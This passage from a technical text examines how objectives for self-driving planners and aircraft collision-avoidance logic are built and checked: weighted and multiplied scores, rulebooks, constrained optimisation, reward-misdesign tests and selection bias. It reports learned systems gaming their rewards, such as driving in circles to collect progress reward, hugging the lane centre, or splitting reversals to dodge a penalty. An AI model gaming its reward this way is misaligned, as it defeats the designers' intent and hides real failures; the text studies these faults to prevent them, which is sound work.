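The new penalties cover driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and ignoring traffic lights (TLC). LK rewards keeping to the lane, and HC and EC are comfort tests. The table gives invented outcomes for one scene. Unless stated otherwise, the car makes 90 per cent of the possible progress and passes every test.

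| What happens | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The ride fails every comfort test | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| The car fails the time-to-collision test | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| The car stands still | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| The car hits a traffic cone | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| The car hits a pedestrian or leaves the road | 0 | 0 |

Because the penalties are multiplied, no amount of progress within a scene can make up for hitting a pedestrian. However, the benchmark averages the scores over all scenes, so more progress in other scenes can make up for it. Suppose a planner makes 80 per cent progress and passes every other test, for an average PDMS of 0.917. If a new version hits someone in one scene out of 100, it needs only 2.2 percentage points more progress in the others to reach the same average.

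*S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to a planner's average subscores. For TransFuser, a network that imitates human drivers, this would give 80.1 per cent instead of the correct 84.0, because failures tend to occur together in the same scenes and a scene that already scores zero cannot lose any more.

The extended score also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke it in the same scene, because the label may be wrong or the manoeuvre justified, such as crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide real failures. They also test each planner again from computer-generated views of positions it might have reached after four seconds. They average the scores from this second test, giving more weight to positions near the planner's own endpoint, and multiply the result by the score from the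 first test.

Multiplying the scores from the two stages gave closer agreement with full simulations than averaging them did. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the full simulation score, compared with 70 per cent for a single-stage score. But the full simulation score also multiplies penalties by a weighted average, so some agreement is expected. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts performance on real roads.

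### What happens when planners optimise the score

Developers soon began to use the score for training as well as testing. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, extended TransFuser with a network that predicts the subscores of many possible paths. It picks a path by combining these predictions with a measure of how human-like the path is. Hydra-MDP scored 91.3 per cent on the public test, against 83.9 for TransFuser and 94.8 for the human drivers. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the finished planner. With such methods, a higher score can reflect better driving or a closer fit to the scoring rules.

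By January 2026, the planner DrivoR had reached 94.6 per cent, according to *Driving on Registers* (2026), almost the same as the human drivers' score. The extended benchmark was much harder. The table shows results for six planners from the extended benchmark's March 2026 leaderboard. The subscores are percentages from the first stage, and the total covers both stages.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Extended comfort (EC) | EPDMS |
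|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF, a camera-only TransFuser | 96.2 | 79.5 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 25.1 |
| NavFormer, with Hydra-MDP's path selection | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.8 | 60.9 | 34.1 |
| ZTRS | 98.8 | 97.5 | 66.6 | 44.0 | 48.1 |
| GuideFlow | 99.5 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| SimScale | 99.5 | 99.1 | 69.6 | 28.4 | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 99.1 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 54.5 |

The four best learned planners hit things and leave the road less often than LTF, but they make less progress and have lower extended comfort scores. The formula rewards this trade-off. SimScale's losses in progress and extended comfort reduce its weighted average by about 11 points compared with LTF, but it leaves the road in about 1 per cent of scenes instead of 20, and any scene in which the car leaves the road scores zero. Designers may want a cautious car, but passengers might reject SimScale's jerky ride.

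The leaderboard does not separate planners that trained on the score from the rest, and the planners also differ in other ways. NavFormer, for example, uses cameras all round the car, while LTF uses only forward-facing ones. The table is therefore consistent with the idea that optimising the score reduces comfort, but does not prove it.

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed is a clearer case, because it uses the original scoring function to select each path and receives perfect information about its surroundings. It came first with 56.6 per cent, but scored only 36.0 for extended comfort in the first stage. Cao and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks had not revealed this weakness.

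### Priority orders and rulebooks

A lexicographic order compares designs on the most important metric first and moves to the next only if they are tied. With NMACs first and alerts second, table A ranks above the other seven because it has the fewest NMACs, even though it has the most alerts.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more flexible version for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function r that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules in which some have priority over others, but the designer can leave the priority between two rules open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

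for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

For every rule on which x does worse, x must do better on a higher-ranked rule. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single order, with no ties, this becomes the lexicographic order.

In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Getting past has the highest priority, so stopping is the worst option. If the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance, the other two options are not comparable, and the manufacturer may choose either. Ranking one above the other determines which option the car takes. In tests with nuTonomy's planning software, the car crossed the boundary when clearance came first and stayed in its lane when lane keeping came first.

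A priority order can still include weights. Censi and colleagues allow designers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and in their test of a lane change near a junction, the weight affected the car's path.

### The cost of a strict order, and tolerances

Under a strict priority order, the smallest gain in a higher metric outweighs any loss in a lower one. A table with 11 NMACs and 9,000 alerts would rank above table A, which has 12 NMACs and 3,000 alerts. Simulated rates are almost never exactly equal, so the second metric would hardly ever affect the ranking. The problem is less severe for a single drive, where most paths cause no collision and tie at zero.

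Even so, another of Censi and colleagues' tests shows the effect. Two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car is moving too fast to stop. When all collisions rank equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding blame ranks above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed, because that vehicle is driving against the traffic and would be to blame.

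Designers can relax the priority order by treating small differences as ties, but pairwise comparisons can then form a cycle. Suppose a difference of up to three NMACs counts as a tie. Table C (17 NMACs, 1,900 alerts) then beats B (15 and 2,300) on alerts, and D (20 and 1,500) beats C on alerts. But B beats D on NMACs, so each table loses to another and none is best.

Measuring the tolerance from the best attainable value avoids the cycle. If the lowest attainable number of NMACs is 12 and the tolerance is five, the designer accepts every table with up to 17 and picks the one with the fewest alerts, which is C. This is the epsilon-constraint method with a limit derived from the best result. Another solution is to build a threshold into the rule. Censi and colleagues define the violation of their clearance rule as

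κ(x) = max(0, C₀ − distance to the obstacle)

so all paths that leave at least the distance C₀ are tied, and lower rules decide between them.

### Noisy rates near the threshold

A design whose true average exceeds a limit can still pass by chance. Suppose the limit is 50 NMACs in 50,000 encounters and a design's true average is 53. That design has more than a one-in-three chance of passing. If the optimiser tests ten such designs on separate samples, at least one will almost certainly pass, and the optimiser may choose it because it issues fewer alerts than designs that truly meet the limit.

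Gelbart and colleagues therefore require a design to meet the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the estimate uses only the design's own sample, the team can then accept at most about 38 NMACs, rather than the nominal limit of 50. Simulating ten times as many encounters shrinks this margin below the limit from about 24 per cent to about 7 per cent, which can allow a design that issues fewer alerts.

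Noise also obscures which design is the best so far. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) address this problem for tests at Facebook in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*. Like the method of Daulton and colleagues for Pareto fronts, theirs averages the improvement over many plausible versions of the true results. In each version, it measures improvement against the best design that meets the limits. They found that this worked better than existing methods on noisy test problems. They also report that teams often prefer to make the final choice by weighing the objectives, limits and uncertainty by hand.

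In a strict priority order, noise in the top metric can determine the whole ranking. Two designs with 45 and 50 NMACs in separate samples may be equally safe, yet the first would rank higher even if it issued thousands more alerts. The tolerance for treating designs as tied on a metric should therefore be at least as large as the random error in the difference between them.

NAVSIM has no simulation noise of this kind, so a deterministic planner gets the same score each time. Training still adds some variation. Three training runs of TransFuser, for example, scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4 per cent. Small gaps can also depend on very few scenes. The first stage of the extended leaderboard has 450 scenes, so a difference of 0.4 points in the collision subscore amounts to about two scenes.

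### When no design meets the limit

If no simulated design meets the limit, there is no best design to improve on, and constrained expected improvement is undefined. Gelbart and colleagues then ignore the objective and simulate the design most likely to meet the limit. *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* (2015) objects that this wastes what the optimiser has learned about the objective. Letham and colleagues instead maximise

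(M − predicted alerts) · P(x meets the limit)

where M is a penalty for having no acceptable design, set higher than any plausible number of alerts. If two designs are equally likely to meet the limit, the optimiser picks the one with fewer predicted alerts.

A search can fail to find a design that meets the limit even when one exists. Ahmadianshalchi, Belakaria and Doppa warn in *Preference-Aware Constrained Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that existing methods can perform badly when acceptable designs make up a small part of the search space. A team may have to run a separate search for the lowest attainable NMAC rate before deciding whether to relax the limit or change the logic.

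Multiplied penalties always produce a score, but it may not help in choosing between paths. If every available path ends in hitting a road user, they all score zero, whether the car is travelling at 5 km/h or 50 km/h. NAVSIM largely avoids such cases by leaving out scenes in which the human driver's path scored below 0.8.

Rulebooks handle infeasible cases best, because Censi and colleagues deliberately left out the concept of an infeasible outcome. They suggest measuring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can. A sensible way to apply this idea to tuning with a limit is to rank the excess over the NMAC limit first and alerts second. The optimiser then reduces the excess until designs meet the limit, and after that minimises alerts.

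### Who sets the thresholds

A regulator can state a limit as a number that outsiders can check, but someone also has to choose the required confidence and the test encounters. NAVSIM takes its weights of 5, 5 and 2 from an existing planner and an earlier competition, and defends them on the grounds that equal weights would have left the top three places in the 2024 competition unchanged. That result is little evidence that the penalties are well chosen, and they influence the score more than the weights do.

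Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, following public debate, should set the rules on safety and liability, because engineers should not decide the most important priorities. They would leave the rest to manufacturers. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

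However, a public ranking would not set the thresholds inside the rules. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance C₀ from data to suit local driving habits, and argue that the higher-ranked safety rules would prevent any harm. But a learned clearance of a few centimetres could satisfy a rule against collisions in the planned path and leave no room for a steering error. Choosing C₀ is therefore partly a safety decision, even if the clearance rule ranks below the safety rules.

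## Checking whether the objective says what its designers want

Whether designers use weights, limits or multiplied penalties, the formula may rank designs in a way they did not intend. They can find many such errors by using a calculator to score a few designs from their metrics before starting a search that takes weeks of computing time.

### What the objective trades for what

Any formula that lets one metric compensate for another implies an exchange rate between them. The slope of the tuning objective V with respect to a metric is the cost of a small increase in that metric. Dividing the slope for NMACs by the slope for alerts therefore gives the number of extra alerts that cost as much as one extra NMAC:

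alerts per NMAC = (∂V/∂y_NMAC) / (∂V/∂y_alert)

where both rates y refer to the same number of encounters.

A weighted sum trades NMACs against nuisance alerts at a constant rate, but that rate depends on what each metric is divided by as well as on the weights. Smith used weights of 0.95 for the risk ratio and 0.05 for the nuisance alert rate, which make one extra NMAC count as much as about 1,310 extra nuisance alerts, rather than the 19 that the weights alone suggest. The risk ratio divides by the 1,429 encounters that ended in an NMAC without a system, and the alert rate divides by the other 98,571. One extra NMAC therefore adds 0.95/1,429 to the objective, and one extra nuisance alert adds 0.05/98,571.

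The objective in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* squares the ratio of each metric to its target. For a metric with weight w, rate y and target t, the objective's slope with respect to y is wy/t². This slope increases with y, so each further event adds a larger penalty when events are already frequent.

| Where the slopes are calculated | Alerts per NMAC | Reversals per NMAC |
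|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu's rates | 12 | 1.0 |
| Design 46, the winner | 68 | 2.3 |
| Design 124 | 26 | 6.0 |

Design 46 has six times ACAS Xu's NMAC rate, so the objective penalises one more NMAC six times as heavily as it would at ACAS Xu's rates, but one more alert only 12 per cent more heavily. There is a case for valuing safety more when it is poor. But at the target itself, the objective penalises an NMAC no more than a reversal, which few engineers would accept if asked directly.

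Slopes describe small changes, but under this formula the slopes halfway between two designs give the exact result for a larger change. Moving from design 46 to design 124 prevents 80 NMACs and 282 reversals in 50,000 encounters but adds 10,000 alerts. At the halfway rates, preventing an NMAC offsets 41 extra alerts and preventing a reversal offsets 13. The improvements therefore offset only about 7,000 of the extra alerts, and design 124 scores worse under the objective. A designer can show colleagues the changes in NMACs, reversals and alerts and ask whether they would reject the move.

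The exchange rate also depends on the encounters used to calculate the metrics. Half of the test encounters that Cone and colleagues selected would end in an NMAC without a system, and it is unclear how the published rates account for this. If the team reweighted the results, the rate of 68 alerts per NMAC at design 46 applies to unselected encounters. If they calculated the alert rate from the harmless half alone, the selected set contains 46 times too many dangerous encounters, and the rate for unselected encounters is about 3,100 alerts per NMAC. Readers need to know which case applies to judge whether the weights are reasonable.

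Converting the rate into money can make it easier to judge. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests expressing all outcomes in a currency, and notes that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If one NMAC in ten is a collision and each collision kills two people, an NMAC costs about $2.3 million. The objective's implied cost per alert is then about $34,000 at 68 alerts per NMAC, and about $750 at 3,100. A designer with no intuition for alerts per NMAC may still know that $34,000 is too much for an unnecessary turn.

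### Pairs of outcomes with an agreed order

Designers can also list pairs of outcomes where everyone agrees which is better, score each outcome with the objective, and check whether the scores rank each pair the same way. One wrongly ranked pair proves that the objective has a fault, but it may have faults if every pair is ranked correctly too.

Knox and colleagues applied such tests to reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, in which the software learns from numerical rewards. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. One test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. This can easily happen when rewards for progress add up over a trip. If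 a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 20 for a collision, a crash after 5 km leaves it with 30 points, while the parked car has none.

The two remaining functions put this pair in the right order but failed a stricter test. If G is the total reward of a trip, there is a probability p of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

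Suppose a successful trip scores 10, a crash scores −50 and staying parked scores 0. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when the probability of a successful trip, p, is 5/6, which means one crash for every five successful trips. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km.

None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, by the team's estimate. The strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as that. The human figures are rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

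The full list has eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| What the check looks for | Result for the driving publications |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 had them, for example for staying near the centre of the lane |
| An order that contradicts general agreement | 7 of 9 preferred the crash to the parked car |
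| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 demanded safer driving than the drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes that the software can learn to use | No catastrophic ones, but one racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | No count; passenger comfort is one example |
| Outcomes that count twice | No count; collision penalties and repair costs can overlap |
| Rewards tuned by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process |
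| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Developers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because a system that is penalised heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better initial policy instead, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also recommend defining the true reward separately from any extra rewards that help the software learn. Of the publications they studied closely, eight used such extra rewards, and none defined the true reward separately.

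ACAS X developers already separate the reward parameters from the tuning objective. A low NMAC penalty inside the decision process does no harm if it produces a logic that a sound objective ranks first. The ordering tests therefore matter most for the tuning objective.

The separation also helps decide when designers may revise an objective after seeing results. Knox and colleagues accept a revision if the observed behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the objective should measure. Cone and colleagues raised the alert weight because their networks were alerting constantly. Their revision meets this condition if they had realised how much they disliked alerts, but not if the higher weight was compensating for training data with too many dangerous encounters, which is a fault in the training rather than the objective.

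For collision avoidance, the equivalent of the parked car is an aircraft without the system. Under the formula of Cone and colleagues, a logic that never alerts would score about 6,470 in the selected encounters, half of which end in an NMAC, and any serious candidate would beat it. At the unselected rate of 544 NMACs in 50,000 encounters, it would score 2.56. A logic that halved those NMACs, matched ACAS Xu on reversals and alerted in half the encounters would score 2.98, which is worse than having no system. Some designers might accept that ranking, but a regulator might not, and the calculation lets them discuss it before the search.

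Reviews since 2021 suggest that the problems in driving research have persisted. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise how reward functions combine objectives and ignore the driving context, and they call for a framework to validate these functions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the reward terms that researchers have used, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car earns at the same rate as a moving one.

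### Scoring the agreement with human rankings

Instead of looking for a single wrong pair, designers can measure how many pairs an objective gets right. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person ranks some trajectories, which are complete records of what the system did, and the reward function ranks the same ones by their total reward. The coefficient is

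σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example uses the rewards of 10, 0 and −50 from above and adds a fourth option, a car that succeeds in 90 per cent of trips and crashes in the rest. Its average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward function ranks the other five pairs as a person would, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The coefficient does not reflect how serious an error is. A reward function that put two equally harmless trips in the wrong order would get the same score as this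 one, which ranks a car that crashes in one trip in ten above a parked car. Designers should therefore read the list of wrongly ordered pairs as well as the score.

In a user study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a simple game in which an agent looks for food and water on a 4 × 4 grid. They picked the one that led to better behaviour 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it, and they rated the task as less demanding when they had it. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the same measure they used to judge the resulting behaviour. The study shows that people can use the coefficient, but it does not test whether a real expert's ranking would lead them to good behaviour.

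In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder task and real judgements. One member of the team compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar landing. Eleven other practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match that person's preferences. The six who could see the coefficient produced reward functions with an average landing success of 63 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other five, and they reported a 30 per cent lower workload. The standard errors of the two success rates were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

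The team therefore also trained reward functions to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient directly. In three standard simulated tasks, these matched or outperformed reward functions trained with the usual method. But once designers optimise the coefficient on a set of comparisons, a high value on that set is no longer independent evidence that the objective reflects what they want, so they need to hold some comparisons back for checking.

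The number of comparisons needed for a reliable score depends on the task. In the grid game, scores from 12 ranked trajectories, which form 66 pairs, correlated highly with scores from 1,200. In the driving game studied in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient predicted people's preferences among trained drivers only once the set of comparisons was large enough. That paper's main experiments used 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably contributed little to their results.

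### Ranking the designs again with other weights

Re-ranking stored designs takes almost no computation, so designers can check how much the top-ranked design depends on the weights. The table shows this check for the five best designs from Cone and colleagues. The last column leaves out designs 52 and 124, which the team rejected as unstable.

| Weights for NMACs, alerts and reversals | Winner among all five | Winner among the three stable designs |
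|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 (original) | 46 | 46 |
| 0.10, 0.76, 0.14 | 124 | 46 |
| 0.05, 0.70, 0.25 | 124 | 46 |
| One third each | 124 | 46 |
| 0, 0.84, 0.16 | 138 | 138 |

If the ratio of the alert weight to the reversal weight stays the same, design 46 ranks first among all five designs only when the NMAC weight is between about 0.002 and 0.092. If every combination of non-negative weights counts equally, design 46 ranks first in about 4 per cent of them and design 124 in about 90 per cent. Among the three stable designs, however, design 46 ranks first in more than 99 per cent of combinations. The choice of design 46 therefore depended much more on rejecting unstable designs than on the exact weights.

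Nobody considers all weights equally plausible, so these percentages show only how sensitive the choice of design is to the weights. They also cover only the five designs, out of 147, that the original weights had selected. Including the others could only reduce the range of weights for which design 46 ranks first. Re-ranking also cannot reveal new designs that a search with different weights would have found.

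Each pair whose order the team has agreed on rules out some weights, just as an expert's answers do in preference elicitation, which can narrow the range to test. If no weights remain, no weighted sum can reproduce the agreed order. If one design scores best throughout the remaining range, the team doesn't need to agree on exact weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, narrow the range in the same way to fit weights, choosing each question so that the answer removes about half of what remains.

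Each answer in Shi and Knox's method narrows the range further, so the answers can never contradict each other. This makes the method efficient, but it also means the method cannot detect an expert who would answer the same question differently the next day. Designers would still have to repeat some of the questions to check for this.

### Safety metrics that disagree with each other

Even if the weights are right, the metrics may measure the wrong thing. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 safety metrics from publications between 1967 and 2022, in up to 51 variants. The comparison covered only one car following another on a straight road, using one set of recordings from German motorways and another from driver-assistance tests with collisions and near misses. Agreement between pairs of metrics averaged 0.650,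 with a standard deviation of 0.262, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

The metrics agreed more where the danger was obvious. Those that classify each moment as safe or unsafe had an average agreement of 0.92 in the recordings with collisions and near misses, but only 0.73 on the motorways. Even the higher figure can make the metrics look more consistent than they are, because two metrics that each labelled a random 90 per cent of moments safe would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance.

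The choice of metric also changed which car looked worst. The table shows four of the metrics for the five cars with enough data.

| Metric | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 | Car 7 |
| Time to collision too short | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% | Car 5 |
| Unsafe under UN Regulation 157 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 1.3% | 13.2% | Car 5 |
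| Estimated probability of leaving a set of safe states | 0.28% | 0.40% | 0.81% | 1.64% | 0.55% | Car 6 |

An optimiser minimising time-to-collision violations would rank car 6 above car 4, although car 6 was involved in collisions and car 4 was not. Car 6 is the safest of the five by the UN metric and the least safe by the metric in the last row. The collision rate is also an imperfect reference, because a car can avoid a collision by luck and these recordings contain few collisions.

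Some of the disagreement comes from the metrics' assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Singh and colleagues also found that the UN metric labels a car unsafe whenever it follows another at more than 60 km/h, which includes most motorway driving. If a designer used this metric as an objective, the optimiser could improve the score by keeping the car at 59 km/h.

Designers use such metrics because actual harm is too rare to guide tuning. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK Department for Transport by Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), distinguishes lagging indicators, which count collisions, from leading indicators, such as near misses and traffic violations. By this definition, an NMAC is a leading indicator. Leading indicators provide far more data, but researchers have not yet established how they relate to the real risk from automated vehicles,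 and cannot do so until the vehicles are on the road. Perren and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds and consider any single measure insufficient.

### How an optimiser exploits a flawed metric

A metric that works well for comparing ordinary designs can fail when an algorithm optimises it, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a metric is the sum of the true harm and an unrelated error, and both vary equally between designs. If an optimiser picks the best of 100 designs by this metric, only half of the apparent advantage over the average design is real, because the search has also selected for a favourable error.

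An optimiser can also find designs for which a metric no longer tracks harm. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They distinguish this from a normal trade-off. Saving fuel by making trips slightly longer can be an overall improvement if the weights are right, since both outcomes matter in themselves. But staying in the centre of the lane matters only because it usually goes with good driving, so an optimiser that pursues it can make the driving worse. In the racing study, the car took slower lines because its reward favoured the centre of the track.

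The definition of an NMAC can cause the same problem. Suppose a new logic changes 50 passes with 90 ft of vertical separation into passes with 110 ft. The NMAC count falls by 50, although the aircraft are only 20 ft further apart and an altimeter error could cancel the difference. Analysts can test for this by storing the closest distance in every encounter and recounting with other thresholds, such as 150 and 200 ft. If the ranking of the designs changes, the top design may have ranked first because of the threshold chosen.

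Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which software earns a reward for every bit of progress towards a goal and learns to drive in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap. The standard remedy is potential-based shaping, which assigns a value Φ to every state and replaces the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ increases by 1 for each kilometre closer to the goal and there is no discounting, the car earns 1 for approaching by a kilometre and loses 1 for moving away again, so a full circle earns nothing. Muslimani and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that, for tasks without a fixed end, such shaping never changes the order of outcomes that have the same distribution of starting states.

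Another documented case comes from collision avoidance, where constant alerting led Cone and colleagues to raise the alert weight. They had also anticipated that the network could avoid the reversal penalty by stopping an advisory for one step before issuing the opposite one, so they added a penalty for ending an alert.

The tuning may have weakened that protection. In the untuned network, reversing an alert and ending one both carried a penalty of 0.05, so stopping an alert and restarting it in the opposite direction saved almost nothing. In design 46, the penalty is 0.0869 for a reversal and only 0.0130 for ending an alert. Reversing therefore carries more than six times the penalty of stopping and restarting, and the same is true of the other four best designs. Stopping first still delays the manoeuvre by at least a step, which may be enough to prevent this behaviour. But the team did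 not report how often alerts stopped and restarted, and the tuning objective did not include it. Some of the 75 per cent reduction in reversals could therefore come from interrupted reversals that the metric does not count. Counting all opposite advisories within, for instance, ten seconds of each other would show whether it does.

Shi and Knox recommend using several different metrics for each goal, chosen so that a system can do well on all of them only by behaving roughly as intended. The metrics need different weaknesses. In one of their examples, peak acceleration stands in for collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian also has a high peak acceleration. Adding a count of emergency stops would make this problem worse, whereas adding the smallest distance to a pedestrian would help.

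### Outcomes that nobody thought to compare

All these checks depend on what someone chooses to compare. Muslimani and colleagues warn that if the ranked trajectories come from a narrow range of situations, the coefficient may miss faults elsewhere. They therefore generated varied behaviour by partly training agents with different reward functions. This widens the range, but only to behaviour that those reward functions encourage.

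An objective gives outcomes with the same metrics the same score, even if they differ in other ways, which is why the objective of Cone and colleagues could not discourage combined manoeuvres. Similarly, an objective that counts only total collisions would allow an automated vehicle to be safer overall but more dangerous for one group, such as pedestrians. Perren and colleagues cite a recommendation by the UK's Law Commissions against this.

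Unwanted behaviour is easy to add to the tests once someone has seen it. Knox and colleagues suggest editing the recorded trajectory just enough to remove the fault, then scoring both versions. If the faulty version scores better, the objective probably contains a loophole. However, the behaviour may not appear until engineers stress-test the finished logic.

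## Checking the optimised logic in new simulations, flight tests and service

Before stress-testing a logic, engineers should simulate it again with new encounters, because the winner of a search usually looks better than it is. Suppose a team tests 100 equally safe designs, each on its own random sample of 50,000 encounters, and every design has a true average of 50 near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability that none of the 100 designs is lucky by more than z standard deviations is

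Φ(z)^100

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability reaches one half at z = 2.46, and on average the luckiest design looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. It would therefore show about 33 NMACs and seem a third safer than the others. In a new sample, the same design would average 50 again.

This selection bias grows slowly with the number of designs searched, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 designs to 3.2 for 1,000. It is smaller if all designs fly the same encounters. In the earlier example where two designs shared 43 of their NMACs, the bias for 100 such designs would fall from about 17 NMACs to about 5. But the optimiser may have adapted the winning design to those particular encounters, so a new set is still necessary.

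The team also has to choose the winner before seeing the new results. Suppose it simulates the five best designs again and picks the one with the best new score. If the five are equally good, that score is still too favourable by about 1.2 standard deviations.

Testing the selected logic on new encounters corrects for luck, but the logic can still perform worse than expected for other reasons. The surrogate model may predict the simulator's results poorly, the simulator may represent real traffic poorly, or the logic may fail in a rare encounter despite good average rates. Engineers need different tests for each.

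### What a surrogate can guarantee

The simplest check on a surrogate is to simulate whatever it recommends. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, built this check into their search for dangerous test cases. They tested a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians, varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. Their surrogate gives an optimistic and a pessimistic prediction for each case. The search skips cases that are unlikely to rank among the best given these predictions and simulates the rest, so simulations determine the final ranking. The search found possible faults that manual testing had missed. However, engineers had to set the weather and road shape by hand, so the search did not vary them, although the system must also work in fog and on curves.

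A surrogate can also support a statistical guarantee about the original system. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) derived one for LAV, a self-driving system that runs in the simulator CARLA. In one scenario, the car in front of LAV brakes. A setting θ specifies that car's speed and braking, the distance between the cars and eight aspects of the weather. The simulator returns ρ(θ), the smallest distance between the cars during the run, which must be at least 0.1 m.

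The team trained a small neural network f to predict ρ. They then took the largest prediction error in K random simulations, λ*, as a safety margin. If

K ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − η, the error exceeds λ* in at most a share ε of all settings. Verification software checks whether f(θ) − λ* is at least 0.1 m for every θ. If so, LAV keeps its distance in at least a share 1 − ε of settings. Li and colleagues chose ε = 1 per cent and η = 0.1 per cent, which requires 1,582 simulations.

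The formula holds only if these simulations were not used to train f. Otherwise λ* would be too small, much as a winning design's score overstates its performance. Li and colleagues do not say whether they kept these simulations separate from the training ones.

They verified three of ten cases, one with emergency braking and two in which LAV followed a pedestrian. An unverified case may still be safe. In the other emergency braking case, the counterexample had a predicted distance of 5.5 m, which was below the margin λ* of 6.9 m.

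The guarantee also leaves out a fault that the team discovered. LAV stopped in the middle of the road for no reason once in one scenario and 26 times in another. The team discarded these runs because they inflated λ*. Discarding the one run in the first scenario lowered λ* from 13.4 to 0.7 m. If the second scenario had 3,000 runs, the 26 stops alone amount to 0.87 per cent, nearly all of the 1 per cent that the guarantee allows.

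Even without discarded runs, the guarantee would apply only to CARLA and to one scenario at a time. It also depends on how often the team sampled each setting, which may differ from how often that setting occurs on the road. A 1 per cent failure rate is also high, because a driver who met such a situation once a week could have a failure about every two years. Lowering ε to one in a million would take almost 16 million simulations.

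### Testing with other encounter models

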